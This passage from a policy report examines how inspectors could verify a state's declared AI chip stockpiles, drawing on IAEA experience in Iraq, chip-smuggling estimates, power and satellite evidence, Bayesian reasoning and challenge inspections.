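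Private audit firms could add inspectors quickly. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent firms to do inspections, because its own staff can't keep up with the number of controlled chips. No accreditation system exists yet. Auditors chosen and paid by the data centers would have the same reasons to be lenient that Phar-Mor's auditors had. An inspectorate could avoid this by collecting fees from all operators and assigning auditors by lottery. A private firm with an office in the inspected country would still be exposed to pressure from that country's government.

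Rivals who inspect each other have the strongest motive to inspect thoroughly. The United States and Russia did this under their missile treaties, and Baker found no known major failure in the strongest of those systems. But the inspections lasted only as long as both sides wanted them. The two countries suspended New START inspections when the COVID-19 pandemic began, while the IAEA kept inspecting throughout it. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. Rivals also have reasons to exaggerate what they find, and other countries can't easily judge which side is right.

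An international body would take longer to set up, but its findings would carry weight with governments outside the dispute. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's nonproliferation inspections, for example, covered only research reactors before they expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities. In a country like the example, a chip inspectorate could similarly start with the 50 large sites, which hold half the chips, and add the others later. Until then, the country could take chips from the other sites without risk of inspectors catching it.

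An international body that sends mixed teams would probably work best, with at least one inspector from a rival state on each visit. That inspector would be motivated to spot dummy servers, and the rest of the team to challenge false accusations. Private auditors could help by watching operators' own stock counts, but the international staff should do the random checks.

### What operators would object to

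Operators would worry most that inspectors learn too much. A declaration reveals where data centers are and how many chips each holds. Baker observes that governments have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all states report the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Inspectors could work under managed access, in which the operator covers or locks away whatever they don't need to see. To check a declared chip, they need to see its label, its position and perhaps a signed response from it, but not the network cabling, customer names or any stored data. The operator could close the doors of all the racks except the chosen one.

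Some procedures proposed for export checks would collect more than this. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the rack map and serial numbers go to BIS or an auditor, and the inspectors' photographs go to a BIS database. That is a sensible way to keep records for one country's export controls, but in an agreement between rivals, a spy who broke into the database would have the layout of every important data center. Inspectors could instead read the rack map on site, photograph only the labels they check, and leave the photographs in the building in a box sealed by both sides.

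Operators of military sites might refuse to let inspectors walk to the rack, even with an escort. Staff could instead bring the chosen server to a room near the entrance while inspectors watched the outside doors to make sure nobody brought it in from elsewhere. Inspectors would learn that the server was in the building, but not that it came from the declared rack.

The second worry is sabotage. January 2025 US rules for approved data centers barred people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services from entering without an escort, so a Chinese inspector would have to be escorted throughout. Equipment is harder to control than people. The stronger tests require inspectors to start a server from their own storage drive, and an operator might fear that the drive carried malicious code. Inspectors could bring several identical drives and let the operator pick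 one for the test and another to take apart. The server has to be offline during the test anyway, which keeps any malicious code from spreading. Afterward, the drive would stay in the building and the operator would reinstall the server's software.

Inspecting chips would cause much less downtime than nuclear safeguards do, where a full inventory usually means shutting the plant. Baker assumed that a nuclear plant loses two days of production a year, or about 0.5 percent. He also assumed that examining one chip takes 100 out of use for a day. Two rounds a year in the example country would take up 46,000 chip-days, or 0.0025 percent of the country's capacity. If the price of an H100 is spread over five years, those chip-days are worth about $0.8 million.

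Inspections could do more harm at large sites, where one training run may use tens of thousands of chips at once. If every visit to a large site stopped the whole building for an hour, the cost would be about $3.2 million a year. Operators could prevent this by moving the work to a spare server before handing over the chosen one, while inspectors watched to make sure nobody swapped the two. A large site that replaces about 225 chips a year needs spares anyway.

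Small sites may not have spare servers. Inspectors could lend them one from their own stock, but an operator that feared sabotage would not connect a server that foreign inspectors had brought. It would have to buy its own spare or do without one of its 25 servers for a few hours.

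## How should sample results be combined with power, trade and intelligence data?

Inspectors learn nothing about undeclared chips by checking declared ones, however many they check. To find undeclared chips, they need evidence independent of the declaration, such as electricity use, satellite images, sales records and informants.

### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year, and Iraq appeared to be complying fully. The buildings they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Thorne led one of the teams the IAEA sent after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open its nuclear sites.

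The first inspection team in Iraq, in May 1991, found most of the declared nuclear fuel but no proof of a secret program, because the Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings and scattered debris to hide the evidence. At a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far larger than such a factory would need. After they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. Experts who had worked on uranium enrichment in the Manhattan Project studied photographs of the Tarmiya buildings, and the discs turned out to be magnets for an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier.

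The second team went looking for the magnets. Guards at a military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

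The inspectors in Iraq had powers that a defeated country could not refuse, and a chip treaty is unlikely to grant such broad authority. But the discovery depended on photographs, intelligence tips, a mismatch in electricity use and a surprise visit, none of which came from Iraq's declaration.

### Judging a state as a whole

For 20 years the IAEA assessed each declared facility separately. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argues that it did so out of habit, since the standard agreement had always obliged the agency to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. After Iraq, the IAEA began to evaluate everything it knew about a state together. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which widened inspectors' access.

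When the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material in a state with both agreements, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and may then inspect less. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that needs one visit a year instead of four because the IAEA is satisfied that the state has no secret plant for extracting plutonium from the spent fuel.

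For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. A chip inspectorate could likewise publish separate conclusions about the declared chips and the whole country, and it should expect the one about the whole country to take years.

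Most of the IAEA's information still comes from states and its own inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency receives about 700,000 accounting entries a year, and tips from other governments and individuals are a very small part of the information it uses. Some of these tips proved accurate and others lacked credibility.

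### Chips that have already gone astray

Smuggling provides the best evidence of how inaccurate official records of AI chips can be. A smuggled chip can make two declarations false, because the country it left may still list it and the country it reached has a reason to leave it out.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

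Epoch AI blended two estimates of smuggled chips. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that reporters and prosecutors say were diverted on the way to their buyers. About nine tenths of these come from the Super Micro case and from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect about a quarter of the volume. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

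The second estimate starts with sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), which gives a median of about 700,000 chips. An earlier study, CNAS (2025), found 132 online listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

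The evidence is strong enough to show that large-scale smuggling took place, but not to determine whether one government was hiding 50,000 chips, because the interval spans 26 times that many.

### What each kind of evidence can show

**Electricity.** Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), so the servers at one of the example country's large sites, which has 50,000 H100s, would draw about 65 MW. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, which gives 74 MW, and then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses, so the whole site would draw 89 to 104 MW at its peak.

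If the country emptied that site, a meter on the supply line would show a sharp drop in load, unless the operator ran heaters or other computers instead. If it took 1 percent of the chips from every site, the load at each large site would fall by only about 1 MW, which ordinary changes in workload and weather would hide. The country's total consumption would not change, because the chips would use the same power at their new location.

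The secret site would then be a new load of roughly 100 MW, but that would not prove it held AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines can draw similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A government could also generate the power off the grid, which would keep the load out of grid data. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

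Inspectors also need to know which chips are using the power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site with about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment in September 2026. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt would then support 2.7 times as much computing. An operator that declared old chips but ran new ones could therefore hide a large increase in computing power while its electricity use stayed the same.

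**Satellite and thermal images.** Analysts recognize AI data centers by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI estimates computing power from the size and number of the cooling units, and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. For the 50,000-chip site, that means an estimate between 36,000 and 70,000 chips.

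Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. But analysts can use images to test an operator's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis did not match satellite images.

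Thermal images can show whether a building is running. The British company SatVu says its images have a resolution of 3.5 meters, day and night (DataCentreNews UK). A declared data center that stayed cold for a month would warrant a visit. However, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state could bury a data center or pump its heat into a large body of water.

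**Production and trade records.** Inspectors can add up the chips that makers shipped to a country, subtract those that were exported or sent for destruction, and compare the result with the declaration. For example, Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, while NVIDIA counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 happens to match the example country's goal quantity. It doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

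Totals for a whole country are less precise. If trade records for the example country were accurate to within 2 percent, the error could be 100,000 chips, or twice the goal quantity. The records would also miss chips made domestically, and Wasil and colleagues warn that buyers can hide behind shell companies. Trade records are therefore most useful for a single owner or shipment, where a gap is easier to notice.

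**Informants and intelligence.** People who work at a secret site can report things satellites can't see. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A state could stop its citizens from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They are also unsure how well national intelligence agencies would work, and the agencies' findings are harder for outsiders to verify.

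### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds of cheating = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the country cheated ÷ chance of the evidence if it didn't)

Suppose an analyst initially sees a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that 50,000 of the example country's chips are missing. A clean sample of 230 chips is one-tenth as likely if the country cheated as it would be if the country were honest and its list perfect. That lowers the odds to 1 to 90, or a probability of about 1.1 percent.

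Suppose that, before the sample, the analyst learned of an unexplained 100 MW load, and that such an anomaly is three times as likely if the country is cheating as if it is not. The odds of cheating rise to 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance. The same clean sample then lowers them to 1 to 30, or about 3.2 percent. Inspectors would need 339 clean checks instead of 230 to bring the chance back down to 1.1 percent.

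Both results assume that a cheating country would take its chips from the declared sites. If it had hidden them before making its first declaration, it would pass every sampling inspection. The table divides the analyst's initial 10 percent probability of cheating equally between these two methods.

| Evidence so far | Honest | 50,000 chips missing from declared sites | 50,000 chips never declared |
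|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Clean sample | 94.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Power anomaly and clean sample | 84.5% | 1.4% | 14.1% |

After the anomaly and the clean sample, the analyst's total probability of a violation is 15.5 percent, higher than at the start. Further sampling would not reduce it much, because nearly all of it now concerns undeclared chips.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

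An analyst can use the formula to multiply the effects of two pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a second intelligence agency also reports the 100 MW load. If it found the load by its own means, and its report is also three times as likely if the operator is cheating, the chance that declared chips are missing would be 9 percent after the clean sample. If both agencies relied on the same photograph, the chance stays at 3.2 percent.

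Epoch AI's smuggling estimate blends one estimate from diversion data with another from resale data, and the two may not be independent. Several smugglers appear in both datasets, and some of the servers on sale in China may have come from the Super Micro scheme. The blended estimate has a narrower interval than either one alone, but that extra precision is justified only to the extent that the two estimates go wrong for different reasons.

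Governments also choose which evidence to pass on. Suppose an innocent building shows a suspicious load 10 percent of the time and a secret data center 30 percent of the time. If an agency examined one building and reported a suspicious load, that report would be three times as likely if the building were a secret data center as if it were innocent. But if the agency examined ten buildings and reported only the suspicious ones, it would have something to report 65 percent of the time if all ten were innocent and 73 percent of the time if one were a secret data center. The report would then be only 1.1 times as likely if there were a secret site, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Inspectors should ask how many places an agency examined, including those where it found nothing.

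A rival might also invent evidence. If it forged a report one time in five when it had no real one, the ratio for a single building would fall from 3 to about 1.6. Inspectors can reduce this risk by checking tips against sources the rival doesn't control, such as commercial satellite images.

Governments will also disagree about the prior probability that declared chips are missing. After the power anomaly and the clean sample, a rival that started at 50 percent would still put the chance at 23 percent, while an ally that started at 1 percent would put it at 0.3 percent. The inspectorate could avoid choosing between them by publishing its findings and detection probability, which each government could apply to its own prior.

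Rockwood recounts that the IAEA faced this objection in 2012, when Russia and other states complained that judging a state as a whole would lead to political and subjective judgments. The IAEA responded with a closed list of six technical factors that it may consider about a state, such as the state's nuclear facilities and its record of cooperation. A chip inspectorate would need a similar list, which should exclude a government's perceived intentions.

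Agencies often can't show their evidence without exposing a spy or revealing what a satellite can detect, and other governments have little reason to trust an accusation when they can't examine the evidence. It is safer to use secret evidence only to decide where to look. The photographs of the Iraqi convoy could convince people who had never seen the intelligence that led to them.

When the IAEA receives a tip, it first questions the state concerned. With chips, that would give a cheating government time to move them, so inspectors should visit before asking questions.

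### Should intelligence choose the sites?

Using intelligence to choose which sites to inspect could save effort, because random visits waste most of theirs on honest sites. A good tip can send inspectors straight to an emptied building that random selection might take years to reach. But whoever supplies the tips controls the inspections. A rival could direct inspectors to the data centers it most wanted to see inside, and a cheating state could feed false leads to foreign agencies to keep inspectors busy elsewhere. Visits based on tips also lack a known detection probability, so a clean result would be hard to interpret.

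The table compares three ways of using 230 checks in the example country, assuming the country has emptied whole sites to collect 50,000 chips. A lead is correct if it names one of the emptied sites.

| Plan | Leads always right | Leads right half the time | Leads always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 230 checks random | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 184 random, 46 at sites named by leads | 100% | 92% | 84% |
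| All 230 at sites named by leads | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The mixed plan beats pure random sampling if the leads are right more than about 37 percent of the time, and lowers the detection probability by only six percentage points if they are useless. It would be better to keep all 230 random checks and fund the visits based on leads separately, so that bad intelligence could never lower the detection probability. An agreement should also fix the random share in advance and apply it everywhere, including at sites that no agency suspects.

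Random visits also protect informants. If inspectors visited only sites that informants had identified, the government would know from each visit that someone had given them information. A few visits based on leads would not stand out among 153 random visits in a round, provided inspectors never revealed which visits these were. Remote location checks could add leads without exposing anyone.

### Inspections on demand

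Inspectors can follow up leads about undeclared sites only if they are allowed to visit those sites. In a challenge inspection, one party demands a visit to a site that isn't on the declared list. Six of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections.

The IAEA's basic agreement allows something similar, called a special inspection, which North Korea refused in 1993. The Additional Protocol made visits to undeclared places more routine. According to the IAEA, inspectors used the protocol in 2019 and 2020 to visit three undeclared places in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each.

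Chips leave no particles behind, so inspectors would have to arrive while the chips were still there or recognize what remained, such as heavy power cables and cooling pipes in a building with no use for them. The servers that hold 50,000 H100s would fill about 40 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each. An agreement should let inspectors watch every exit as soon as they arrive and hold any vehicle until they have looked inside.

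If inspectors traced the anomalous 100 MW load to a cryptocurrency mine, the analyst's estimated probability that the country has undeclared chips would fall from 14 percent to about 5 percent, where it stood before the load was detected. It would not fall further, because the visit rules out only one building and the chips could be in another.

Governments would worry that rivals might use these visits to harass them or to spy on factories and military bases. An agreement could limit each party to a few demands a year and let the host cover equipment unrelated to AI. It must also specify what happens if the host refuses. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusal could itself count as a violation and create a presumption that the state is hiding something worse. Without such a rule, a government with a secret data center would be better off refusing the visit.
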